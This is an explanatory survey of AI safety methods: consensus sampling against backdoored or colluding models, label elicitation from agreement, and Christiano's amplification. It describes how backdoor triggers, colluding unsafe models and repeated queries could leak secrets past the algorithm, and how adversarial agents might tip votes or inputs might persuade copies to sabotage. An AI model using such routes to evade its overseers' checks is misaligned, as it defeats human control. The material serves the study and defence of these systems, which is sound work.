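| What counts as unsafe | Risk of a model picked at random | Risk of consensus sampling | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| u only | 0.34 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| b only | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| b and u | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.8 |

Someone who thinks it unsafe to leave a worried person without help will count b as the unsafe output. The limit of 0.78 is then correct but gives little assurance, and a limit above 1 would give none. Under this definition, consensus sampling is also less safe than choosing a model at random, because Models 1 and 2 both refuse often and the algorithm favours outputs they have in common. Model 3, which never refuses, is now the safest of the three. The guarantee holds for every admissible definition, but its strength depends on how safe the components are under that definition, and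 it does not ensure that consensus sampling is safer than a random choice.

The theorem also treats abstention as safe. Anyone who objects to refusals will probably also object to getting no answer, and counting abstentions as unsafe raises the risk under their definition to 0.49.

This makes the guarantee useful only for harms that a well-behaved model almost never causes. Kalai said in his talk that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, might work on today's models 5 per cent of the time, and that a guarantee of no more than ten times that rate is not very useful. But the chance that an honest model writes a program containing somebody else's secret message should be so small that ten times that chance is still tiny.

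Consensus sampling also protects better against backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, than against jailbreaks. To get a backdoor past it, an attacker has to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models, whereas a jailbreak often works on many models without any tampering. The algorithm has no defence against a harmful answer that all the models are likely to give, just as a vote has none against correlated errors.

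### Overlap and abstention

If the safe models overlap little, the algorithm will mostly abstain. In the example, Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.39 + 0 = 0.89. Kalai and colleagues prove that when two of three models are safe, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most (1 − overlap/2)^R, whatever the third model does. In the example, this limit is 9.5 per cent, slightly above the true figure. With an overlap of 0.2, the limit is 0.9^R, and the developer might need 22 rounds to bring abstention below 10 per cent.

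They prove a similar limit for larger groups, as long as a majority of the models are safe. Without a safe majority, the limit on risk still holds, but the unsafe models can force the system to abstain. If the developer in the example set s = 1, the system would never answer, because each of the three answers has zero probability under at least one model.

Harmless models can have almost no overlap on long free-form text. Suppose two models write equally good answers but differ slightly in style. At each of many points they choose between two wordings, and one model picks the first wording 60 per cent of the time while the other picks it 40 per cent. Their overlap is 80 per cent for a single choice, about 4 per cent for a text with 100 independent choices, and less than one in a billion for 1,000 choices. The algorithm would then reject nearly everything, although no reader would see anything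 wrong with either model's answers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has also given an example of good agents that cannot agree.

The choices in real text depend on each other. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model tends to continue whatever punctuation style the text already has, even one it would rarely have started with. If both models do this, the punctuation of a whole page counts as one choice, and the overlap stays high. The researchers still expect little overlap between current language models on long answers, and more on answers with a fixed form, such as a yes-or-no decision, a chemical formula or a person's name.

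Kalai and colleagues prove that any other rule for accepting answers that abstains no more often than theirs must allow a higher multiple of the safe models' risk in the worst case. A developer who wants fewer abstentions therefore has to find models that overlap more or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Tests on bit strings, images and text

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random strings of 64 bits. One safe source set each bit to 1 half the time, and another did so 52 per cent of the time. The unsafe source fixed some of the bits to spell a secret message, and any string containing the message counted as unsafe. They varied the message's length from 1 to 16 bits and the number of rounds from one to five, and ran 20,000 trials for each combination.

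A one-bit message appears by chance in half of all strings, so the safe sources are also "unsafe" half the time, and the algorithm has little basis for rejecting the message. A 16-bit message appears by chance about once in 65,000 strings, and with five rounds the theorem limits the risk to roughly one in ten thousand. The results followed this pattern. The algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly and abstained less often when given more rounds.

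The next experiment used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, with 30 short prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a number in each picture that viewers could not see. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. It abstained on 37 per cent of the prompts with one round, 23 per cent with two, 10 per cent with three and none with four.

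This was an easy test, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a sanity check. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, whereas independently built models would not. The unsafe source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture a probability of 0, so its pictures stood out as much as possible. The theory predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent here. The observed rates are consistent with that for a sample of 30, though the lack of abstentions at four rounds was partly luck. The data from these 30 prompts alone also can't rule out a true rate of unsafe pictures as high as 12 per cent.

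Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on text in *Defense via Consensus*, to compare it with their own method. They made groups of four models by fine-tuning copies of one small language model. All four learned to classify short requests and to answer in a fixed format. They also learned to give medical advice, but one to three of them learned it from harmful examples. With s = 1 and up to 20 rounds, consensus sampling returned 321 to 326 of 360 classifications, but only one or two of 80 medical answers.

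Length was only one reason. In the group with one badly trained model, Narang and colleagues also tried s = 3, which means no single model can veto an answer. The system then returned 78 of the 80 medical answers, one of which was harmful. The three well-trained models were trained on the same data and differed only in the random numbers used, so they overlapped far more than models from three different companies would.

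The system did well, but the theorem's guarantee was of no use in this case. The three well-trained models gave harmful advice about 4 per cent of the time on average, so the guaranteed limit of 20 times that average was over 80 per cent. The system's actual rate was 1 in 80. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the badly trained model was not designed to defeat the algorithm.

A small difference in format between models can stop the system from answering. In another experiment, Narang and colleagues trained two models to begin every answer with a label, with a different label for each model. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests because neither model would ever have produced the other's label.

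### Making models overlap

Kalai and colleagues treat low overlap as an engineering problem, and point out that later researchers made the copyright method more practical. One of their proposals starts with a small, simple model that probably can't hide messages or plant security holes. Several large models each give it a short hint, and it writes the answers itself. The large models could also check the answers at the end, or developers could train the large models to stay close to the small model's style. Another option is to give one model several sets of safety instructions and treat each version as a separate component.

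These proposals make the components more alike, which can also give them the same faults. If every answer comes from the same small model, any mistake it makes without a hint will look like agreement. The method needs models that are similar in their good answers and different in their bad ones, and nobody has shown how to train such a group. Kalai said in his talk that he did not know how developers would get good models in the first place.

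Narang and colleagues avoid most abstentions by looking for agreement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the models disagree about how to continue, their most cautious rule uses the original model, before fine-tuning. This rule answered every medical question, and only three or four of the 80 answers were harmful, even when three of the four models had been trained on harmful examples. But the rule had a safe model to fall back on, since the original model gave only one harmful answer in 80. A developer who doesn't trust the original model would not have that protection.

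Agreement on each token also gives a much weaker guarantee for a long text. Vyas and colleagues applied their copyright method token by token to two language models trained on separate data. Each token raised the limit on the risk by a factor of about 1.17 on average, which compounds to about seven million over 100 tokens. This hardly matters for copyright, because a model that has never seen a 100-token passage has almost no chance of writing it. But if a safe model causes some harm once in a million answers, multiplying that risk by seven million gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

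### Assumptions the theorem depends on

The developer has to guess how many models are safe, and the algorithm doesn't check the guess. If only one of the three models in the example were safe and the developer still set s = 2, the limit would include the risk of an unsafe model and could easily exceed 1. The algorithm also needs the probability each model assigns to an answer, which many companies don't reveal.

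The theorem applies to one request at a time. For a given prompt, running the algorithm is equivalent to drawing R answers from the safe models and letting the unsafe models choose which one to return, or to return none. That choice has R + 1 possible results, so it can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information. With three rounds, the limit is only two bits per answer, but an attacker who reached it every time could pass on a 60-bit secret in 30 requests.

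Some harms also cannot be defined as a set of unsafe outputs. A model that recommends men for jobs more often than equally qualified women does harm through the pattern of its recommendations, even though each one may look fine by itself. A harmful plan can likewise be spread over several requests that each look harmless. Kalai and colleagues say that their framework does not cover such cases. The framework therefore does not cover every definition of safety, even though it covers every definition of an unsafe output.

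### Replacing abstention with an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025), a follow-up by Cui, Fu and colleagues, objects to the abstentions in consensus sampling. It argues that a system for medicine or programming has to answer ordinary requests, and that unsafe models can work together by giving good answers a very low probability. The algorithm then rejects those answers, which makes harmful ones relatively more likely.

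Their algorithm, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. It is the same as the original until all R rounds have failed. It then goes back to the rejected answers and keeps up to s of those that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave that answer, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

Cui and colleagues tested both algorithms in simulations using probabilities from small language models, with altered copies representing the unsafe models. Their "safe rate" is the share of requests that receive an answer from a safe model. They didn't judge the answers, so a harmful answer from a safe model counts as safe. The table gives results as percentages of all requests. The last column is what remains after subtracting the safe rate and the abstentions.

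| Setting | Algorithm | Answer from a safe model | Abstention | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Original | 20.4 | 71.8 | 7.8 |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable | 82.9 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5 | 83.0 | 15.6 |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 67.9 | 0 | 32.1 |

Cui and colleagues report a fivefold increase in the safe rate, averaged over their settings. The new algorithm is much more useful, and a larger share of its answers comes from safe models. But the share of requests answered by an unsafe model roughly doubles. This may be a good trade for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it is a bad one for the hidden security holes that Kalai and colleagues had in mind, where one bad answer can do great damage and an abstention does little harm.

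The new guarantee is also weaker, because *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* adds a term to the original limit on risk, equal to the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. This term shrinks as R grows, and Cui and colleagues call it negligible, which it is if the models overlap well. If they barely overlap, nearly every request reaches the fallback, and the limit on risk is close to the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe, which could be high.

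The fallback can also favour a rogue model. In the worked example, the fallback ranks the remaining answers by the highest probability that any one model gives them, and Model 3 gives the dangerous dose a probability of 1. The fallback therefore selects that dose whenever it is among the last two candidates, which happens in almost half of the cases that reach the fallback. This raises the overall risk of a dangerous dose from about 1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

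Cui and colleagues also describe a version that learns from feedback. When an answer later proves unsafe, the system finds the model that gave it the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. In their simulations, about 90 per cent of the models it singled out were unsafe. But someone must judge whether the answer was unsafe, which requires the definition that consensus sampling was supposed to avoid.

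## Learning labels from agreement when nobody supplies the answers

Consensus sampling avoids labelling any answer as safe or unsafe, but developers often need such labels, for instance to train a filter or to decide which reviewers to trust. Statisticians have known since the 1970s that agreement among raters can reveal how accurate each rater is, even if nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for doing this with medical records. The method starts from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority opinion, and estimates each rater's error rate against that guess. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

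With three raters and yes-or-no labels, a pocket calculator is enough. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use this shortcut to produce training labels from unreliable sources. Suppose that rater 1 labels an answer correctly with probability p₁, whether the answer is safe or unsafe, that raters 2 and 3 do so with probabilities p₂ and p₃, and that all three make their mistakes independently. Raters 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of

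p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Doubling this rate and subtracting 1 gives a number, m₁₂, that factors:

m₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give m₁₃ and m₂₃ in the same way. Multiplying m₁₂ by m₁₃ and dividing by m₂₃ removes raters 2 and 3 from the equation:

(2p₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of answers, raters 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and raters 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. Then m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.32 and m₂₃ = 0.24, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64 and p₁ = 0.9. The same steps give p₂ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.7, without anyone checking a label.

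But 0.64 also has a negative square root, and accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would produce exactly the same agreement rates. We therefore cannot tell from these rates whether a panel is good or has swapped the words "safe" and "unsafe". Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, resolve this ambiguity by assuming that more than half of the raters do better than chance, an assumption that has to come from outside the data.

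### When mistakes coincide

Real raters are often better at one kind of case than the other, so each has two error rates. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count seven unknowns for three raters, which are their six error rates and the true share of positive cases. The raters' labels can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations supply exactly seven independent numbers. Three raters are therefore the minimum, and they leave no spare information for testing whether their mistakes are independent. A fourth rater makes a test possible, though the test may miss a real dependence.

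Walter and Irwig apply the method to three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. Readers 1 and 3 had nearly identical estimated error rates, each missing about a quarter of the true cases. Reader 2 appeared to miss 36 per cent and to raise about three times as many false alarms. Walter and Irwig warn that reader 2 may have been less accurate, may have used different criteria, or may only have looked worse because the other two made the same mistakes, and the X-ray readings fit all three explanations.

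Shared mistakes can badly distort the estimates. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, checked the method on three hearing tests that 666 people had taken. A reliable diagnosis was also available, so they could compare the estimates with the truth.

| | Estimate from agreement | True value |
|---|---|---|
| People with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Impaired people detected by tests 1, 2 and 3 | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
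| Unimpaired people wrongly flagged by tests 1, 2 and 3 | 13%, 13%, 31% | 40%, 36%, 54% |

The tests tended to be wrong about the same people, and the method counted their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It estimated a 99 per cent chance of impaired hearing for anyone who tested positive three times, but only 63 per cent of those people had it. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so accuracy estimates based on their agreement will probably be too high as well.

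*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* reviews statistical models that allow for such correlations. But each model has to assume some pattern of dependence, and Pepe and Janes cite work in which different assumed patterns gave very different accuracy estimates for the same data.

### Accurate about what?

Suppose now that the three raters, whose pairs agree 74, 66 and 62 per cent of the time, call an answer safe if it sounds polite to them. They recognise politeness correctly 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. The calculation gives the same three accuracies as before, but if half of the answers are polite and tone has nothing to do with safety, each rater is right about safety only half the time.

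The equations recover whatever hidden property the raters share, regardless of the word "safe" on the form. A defender of the method can't blame the result on a failure of the independence assumption, because these raters do make independent mistakes about tone. It is their mistakes about safety that coincide, whenever a polite answer is dangerous. By assuming independence, the developer in effect chooses which property the raters are measuring, without looking at any answers.

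A contested definition causes a related problem. Suppose raters 1 and 2 apply one admissible definition of safety without error, rater 3 applies another without error, and the two definitions give the same verdict on 80 per cent of answers. The formula then gives raters 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100 per cent and rater 3 an accuracy of 80 per cent. Rater 3 has made no mistakes, but the method treats the majority's definition as the standard and counts her disagreements with it as errors.

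Doctors have the same difficulty with illnesses that lack a settled definition. The study plan *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* proposes this kind of analysis for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on the grounds that there is no true standard against which to calibrate the diagnostic criteria. Pepe and Janes object that a test's accuracy at detecting a disease is not well defined if nobody has defined the disease. The later journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that users of the method must justify their assumptions partly through a clear clinical definition of the disease. A developer who turns to agreement because there is no definition of safety cannot meet that condition.

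### Labels that predict one another

Logical rules add information that agreement alone lacks. If a classifier labels the same animal as both a cat and a dog, at least one label is wrong, regardless of how the other classifiers label it. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, combined such rules with agreement rates to estimate classifiers' accuracies to within a few percentage points on four real data sets.

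*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) presents contrast-consistent search, a method that pairs each question with the answers "yes" and "no" and looks for a pattern in a single language model's internal activity that gives the two versions opposite truth values. Truth satisfies this logical rule, but so do many other features. For example, a detector satisfies it by marking "yes" as true whenever the question mentions a month and "no" as true otherwise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the rule, and in their experiments the method found whichever feature was most prominent.

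*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) added a stronger requirement. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with unlabelled examples and a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training on human feedback. The algorithm searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. To score a set of labels, it hides each label in turn, shows the model all the others, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden one. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and subtracts a penalty for contradictions.

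Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. Labels that favour both honesty and correct code score well because a model given one of these labels can easily predict the other. Reversing all four labels would be just as consistent, but the model gives that version a lower probability because it has learned how people use the word "harmless". The model's knowledge of language therefore determines which way round the labels should go, which the answers of three anonymous raters could not.

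The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately because later steps corrected many of them. The penalty for contradictions mattered more on some tasks than others. Without the penalty, the algorithm could score well by giving every example the same label, and it almost always did so when comparing chatbot replies.

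Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Labels from people or an answer key | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from the coherence search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
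| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Without any examples, the pretrained models scored 48, 60 and 50 per cent on the first three tasks, while contrast-consistent search scored 67, 63 and 53 per cent. Human judges were only about 60 per cent accurate on the blog posts, so the search recovered an ability that people could not have taught by labelling.

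Comparing replies is the task closest to safety, but it also has the weakest standard of correctness. Wen and colleagues treated the majority opinion of four people as the right answer, while the human training labels came from one person per pair. The search therefore matched the majority view of a small group slightly better than single annotators' labels did. This result is useful, but it measures agreement with four people, who may have shared a view that another reasonable person would reject.

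In a larger experiment, Wen and colleagues used a faster version of the algorithm to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and used its scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant did as well as one whose reward model was trained on high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. These results came from a separate reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so the safety result shows agreement with that model's standard of safety.

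### Where the supervision comes from

Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and labeled that one as better. The model had to judge which poem was better without being told about this preference, and it had no way to infer it from the poems. The method did no better than guessing. It can only bring out concepts that the model already has.

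Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical explanation in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of labels as its joint probability under the model, so coherent labels are ones the model could describe briefly. Learners often avoid overfitting by penalising complicated solutions, and the penalty depends on what the learner expects in advance. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among such penalties, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the expectations closest to the process that generates the right labels. A pretrained model is usually the closest available approximation to that process, and the supervision comes from the human writing it learned from.

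This theory explains the successes on maths, where one process generates the right labels. It gives less reason to expect success when the definition of safety is contested, because different admissible definitions generate different labels and the theorem provides no way to choose between them. Qiu and colleagues compare coherence optimization to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state a person reaches by revising principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Philosophers still debate when people who do this will reach the same views.

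### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests made these methods look better than they are. The datasets usually had no feature more prominent than truth, contained similar numbers of true and false examples, and asked only questions with definite answers. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages and used them to test prompting methods and probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. Some of the probes were trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that they would also work on harder ones.

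They used a method that needs less compute in place of Internal Coherence Maximization. It relabels the examples several times, using the model's previous labels as a guide. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared such methods with the original in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, and this one produced labels of similar accuracy. The results are therefore good but indirect evidence about the original algorithm.

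Canavan and colleagues gave a model pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. To add a prominent feature that competed with truth, they told the model that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This reduced most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually reduced it by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. Another dataset contained politicians' statements, which the model could sort by political leaning or by factual accuracy. Even when the prompt specified factual accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better.

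The second challenge was imbalanced training data. A developer who wants to detect malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, so Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The imbalance did not affect the training of the probe that had learned to compare numbers, so it reached 0.87 with the larger of two models, but it reached only 0.67 with the smaller one. On maths problems, the researchers were surprised that imbalance did not hurt two kinds of probe, which did at least as well when every training solution was wrong.

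For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objective answer, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give right solutions high truth scores, wrong ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. The researchers measured how much of the total spread in scores came from the maths. This share is 50 per cent if a method treats both kinds of claim alike, and approaches 100 per cent if the political claims cluster in the middle. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but none of those that worked without labels for the task reached 60 per cent, which means they gave political claims scores about as confident as those they gave maths solutions.

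Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was artificial. Some methods simply separated the maths from the politics. Still, overconfidence on normative questions is a serious fault in a safety-labelling method. If a society has not decided which risks it accepts, a good method should return an uncertain score, and these methods showed little sign of doing so.

Canavan and colleagues hoped that a large group of probes would include some that tracked truth, even if the most prominent feature was something else. They combined up to 256 probes, either by vote or by giving more weight to those that did well on the easy task. On the politicians' statements, groups built from the main directions of variation in the model's activity were the only methods that tracked factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. Neither kind of group was reliable across all three challenges, nor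 was training a probe on the easy labels and consistency together.

### When agreement could recover "safe"

For a coherence search to find the right labels for "safe", the model must already have the concept, and the concept must stand out more than competing concepts. The first condition probably holds for much of what people mean by safety. Models have been trained on a great deal of text about poisons, fraud and computer security, and a capable one may recognise a dangerous dose better than most reviewers.

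The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a developer ran the search on a thousand answers to medical questions like the one about a cough. "Safe means that the answer declines to help" would give labels that predict one another very well, because refusals are easy to recognise from their first few words. "Safe means that no dose is wrong" would require the model to check each dose, so those labels might predict one another less well. The search could then return the first set, which fits one admissible reading of "safe", with no sign that there was another.

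A developer could instead run the search separately with each admissible definition in the prompt. Wen and colleagues propose something similar. People would write the principles, the algorithm would label which replies follow them, and people would then check that the model had understood the principles as intended. This is the most promising use of the method, because people choose the definitions and the model only labels. But the example of the politicians' statements shows that a model asked to label one property can label another instead.

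Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed. Labels that track tone instead of safety will still predict one another and contain no contradictions. To detect the problem, a developer needs cases where tone and safety don't match, such as courteous answers with a lethal dose and curt answers with sound advice, and a person who can tell which answers are safe. Labelling a few hundred such cases would take far less work than labelling a whole training set, but it would only rule out the properties, such as tone, that somebody thought to test for.

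## Amplification: making a safer agent out of many copies of a flawed one

Checking a labelling method requires a person who can tell a safe answer from a dangerous one. For some questions no such person exists. For example, nobody can read every program on a large computer network and judge whether the whole is secure. Around 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to extend one person's judgement to such questions. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answer in one step, and the cycle repeats with this better model.

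### The cycle

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call this method iterated amplification. Let H be the person and X the model. Training has four parts, which run side by side:

1. H takes a question, asks copies of X a series of subquestions, and composes an answer from the replies.
2. A second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines replies, so that H doesn't have to handle every question.
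3. This imitator of H works with copies of X to answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without any subquestions.

In the notation of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, each new agent is A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is a human and distilling means training a fast model to imitate a slow group. At first the agent answers at random, so H can only answer questions a person could answer alone. Once the agent has learned those simple answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which the agent then learns too. If all goes well, the agent eventually approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of H.

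To judge whether an answer about a three-week cough is safe, H might ask copies of X to list the medicines it mentions, look up the largest safe dose of each, and name the illnesses that begin with a long cough. H would still have to decide how to weigh a small chance of missing a serious illness against worrying a healthy person. Christiano and colleagues have no separate measure of a good answer, and they say the standard is implicit in how H combines the replies. H's way of combining them therefore takes the place of the missing definition of safety, and X learns it along with the facts.

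They tested the cycle on five puzzles with exact answers. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to predict an item's position after up to 63 moves. To find its position after 40 moves, H asks where the item is after 20, then where an item starting there would be after 20 more. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The cycle used about twice as much computation per question, but it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

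In these experiments, a short program played the part of H and split each question correctly. The results therefore show that the cycle can keep to the implicit standard when that standard is exact. They don't show what happens when a person supplies a vague one, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can split up real tasks.

### Errors that grow with each round

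A group that relies on many answers has many chances to go wrong. If H consults ten copies that each fail 1 per cent of the time, and one bad reply ruins the result, the group fails almost 10 per cent of the time. A model that imitates this group fails at the same rate, so a group of ten such models fails 63 per cent of the time, and one more round brings the rate close to 100 per cent.

Christiano therefore treats amplification as three separate problems. Capability amplification combines many weak runs of an agent into a stronger agent. Reliability amplification lowers the chance that the agent fails at random. Security amplification makes inputs on which the agent always fails harder to find.

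To make a flawed agent more reliable, Christiano proposes starting three runs of it and letting them discuss the problem. He assumes that each run is aligned with probability 1 − e, meaning it tries to do what its overseer wants, and is an adversary with probability e. Each run proposes an action and then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

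| Adversaries among the three runs | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − e)³ | A good action |
| One | 3e(1 − e)² | Depends on whether the two aligned runs can recognise good proposals |
| Two or three | 3e² − 2e³ | Probably a bad action |

The middle row decides whether the method works. Let q be the chance that the adversary's proposal wins when the other two runs are aligned. The group then fails with probability

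3e(1 − e)²q + 3e² − 2e³.

If the aligned runs can't tell good proposals from bad ones, q is one third and the group fails about as often as a single run. If they always recognise each other's proposals as good, q is zero and the failure rate falls to about 3e², as in an ordinary majority vote. If the adversary's proposal still wins one time in ten and e is 1 per cent, the group fails 0.3 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as an ordinary vote would.

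The discussion also takes up time that the agents could have spent on the problem, so the gain in reliability costs some capability. Let one round of reliability amplification divide the failure rate by R and reduce capability by Δ, and let one round of capability amplification multiply the failure rate by R′ and increase capability by Δ′. Some mixture of the two improves both if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

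Each side compares the change in capability with the change in reliability. For example, suppose a capability round adds 3 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while a reliability round removes 1 unit of capability and makes failures a third as common. Two capability rounds and five reliability rounds then add 1 unit overall and cut the failure rate by a factor of 2.4. If each reliability round removed 2 units instead, no mix of rounds would improve both capability and reliability. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain to hold.

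The prospects are better if voting does turn e into 3e². If a capability round makes failures ten times as common, a vote afterwards brings the failure rate to 300e², which is an improvement whenever e is below 1 in 300. If it takes two such rounds to make up for the capability lost in the vote, e has to start below 1 in 30,000. The scheme can therefore improve only an agent that is already very reliable.

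### When good agents cannot agree

Christiano also gives a case in which no voting method can help. A question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each run of the agent picks one of the hundred at random, so three runs will nearly always give three different answers. If the runs with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, voting can't tell the bad answer from the good ones, and the failure rate can't fall below 1 per cent.

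Consensus sampling would not help here either. Every copy gives all hundred answers the same probability, so the copies' distributions overlap completely and the algorithm accepts the first answer it draws, with a 1 per cent risk. To do better, an agent has to recognise the quality of an answer it would not have given itself. The agents must therefore already share some criterion for good answers, even if nobody has written it down.

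A contested definition of safety could prevent this. Two honest agents with different admissible definitions might each approve only their own proposal. If the adversary does the same, all three proposals tie, and the group picks the bad one a third of the time.

Long projects make agreement harder still. Three good agents may each have a sensible plan that the others don't know in detail. Choosing one agent's first step commits the group to that agent's plan, and the other two can't carry on if that agent later fails. Christiano argues that the agents must therefore build a shared plan that any of them could continue, which is more than ordinary voting requires.

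The agents must also be about equally capable. A much cleverer adversary may lose every vote on its own proposals and still do damage by tipping the choice between two honest proposals towards one with a flaw that the other agents can't see.

### Inputs that fool every copy

Reliability amplification assumes that the agent fails at random. But if an argument persuades an agent to sabotage its task, it will persuade ten copies of that agent too, and their vote will be unanimous. Christiano calls such an input an attack. He measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly. He admits that "behaves badly" is slippery, but roughly takes it to mean that the agent fails to do even approximately what people want.

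His proposed defence, which he calls meta-execution, prevents any copy from seeing the whole input. One copy receives a description of the question and breaks it into parts, and other copies break those parts down further, so each copy sees only small fragments. If every fragment is simpler than the simplest attack on one copy, no copy encounters an attack. An attacker must then find a more complicated input to subvert the group, and building groups out of groups should raise the difficulty again each time.

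This argument needs a measure of how complicated a question is. Christiano imagines a person who draws up questions at random, using a mixture of harmless strategies. Half the time, the strategy is to think of some other question and pick one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, then its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

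Using logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits.

A subquestion is simpler than the original question if many other questions could have led to it. "When did this happen?" might come up in deciding whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. If 100 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion, and each of them has 16 subquestions, the process produces that subquestion at least 100/32 (about three) times as often as any one of the originals, which makes it at least 1.6 bits simpler. But if a subquestion repeats almost all of the original, very few other questions lead to it, and it may be no simpler. Christiano was sure that someone would find a better measure of simplicity.

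He also suggested testing how safe the simplest questions are. A person who writes one every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and a larger team, with some deliberate searching, could cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He was fairly confident that this many would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but not that 10³⁰ would contain none. One weakness of the test is that somebody has to notice when an attack succeeds. A tester would easily notice if a person started shouting, but might not notice that a bad argument had persuaded them, especially if it had persuaded the tester too.

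### A magic phrase and a compelling argument

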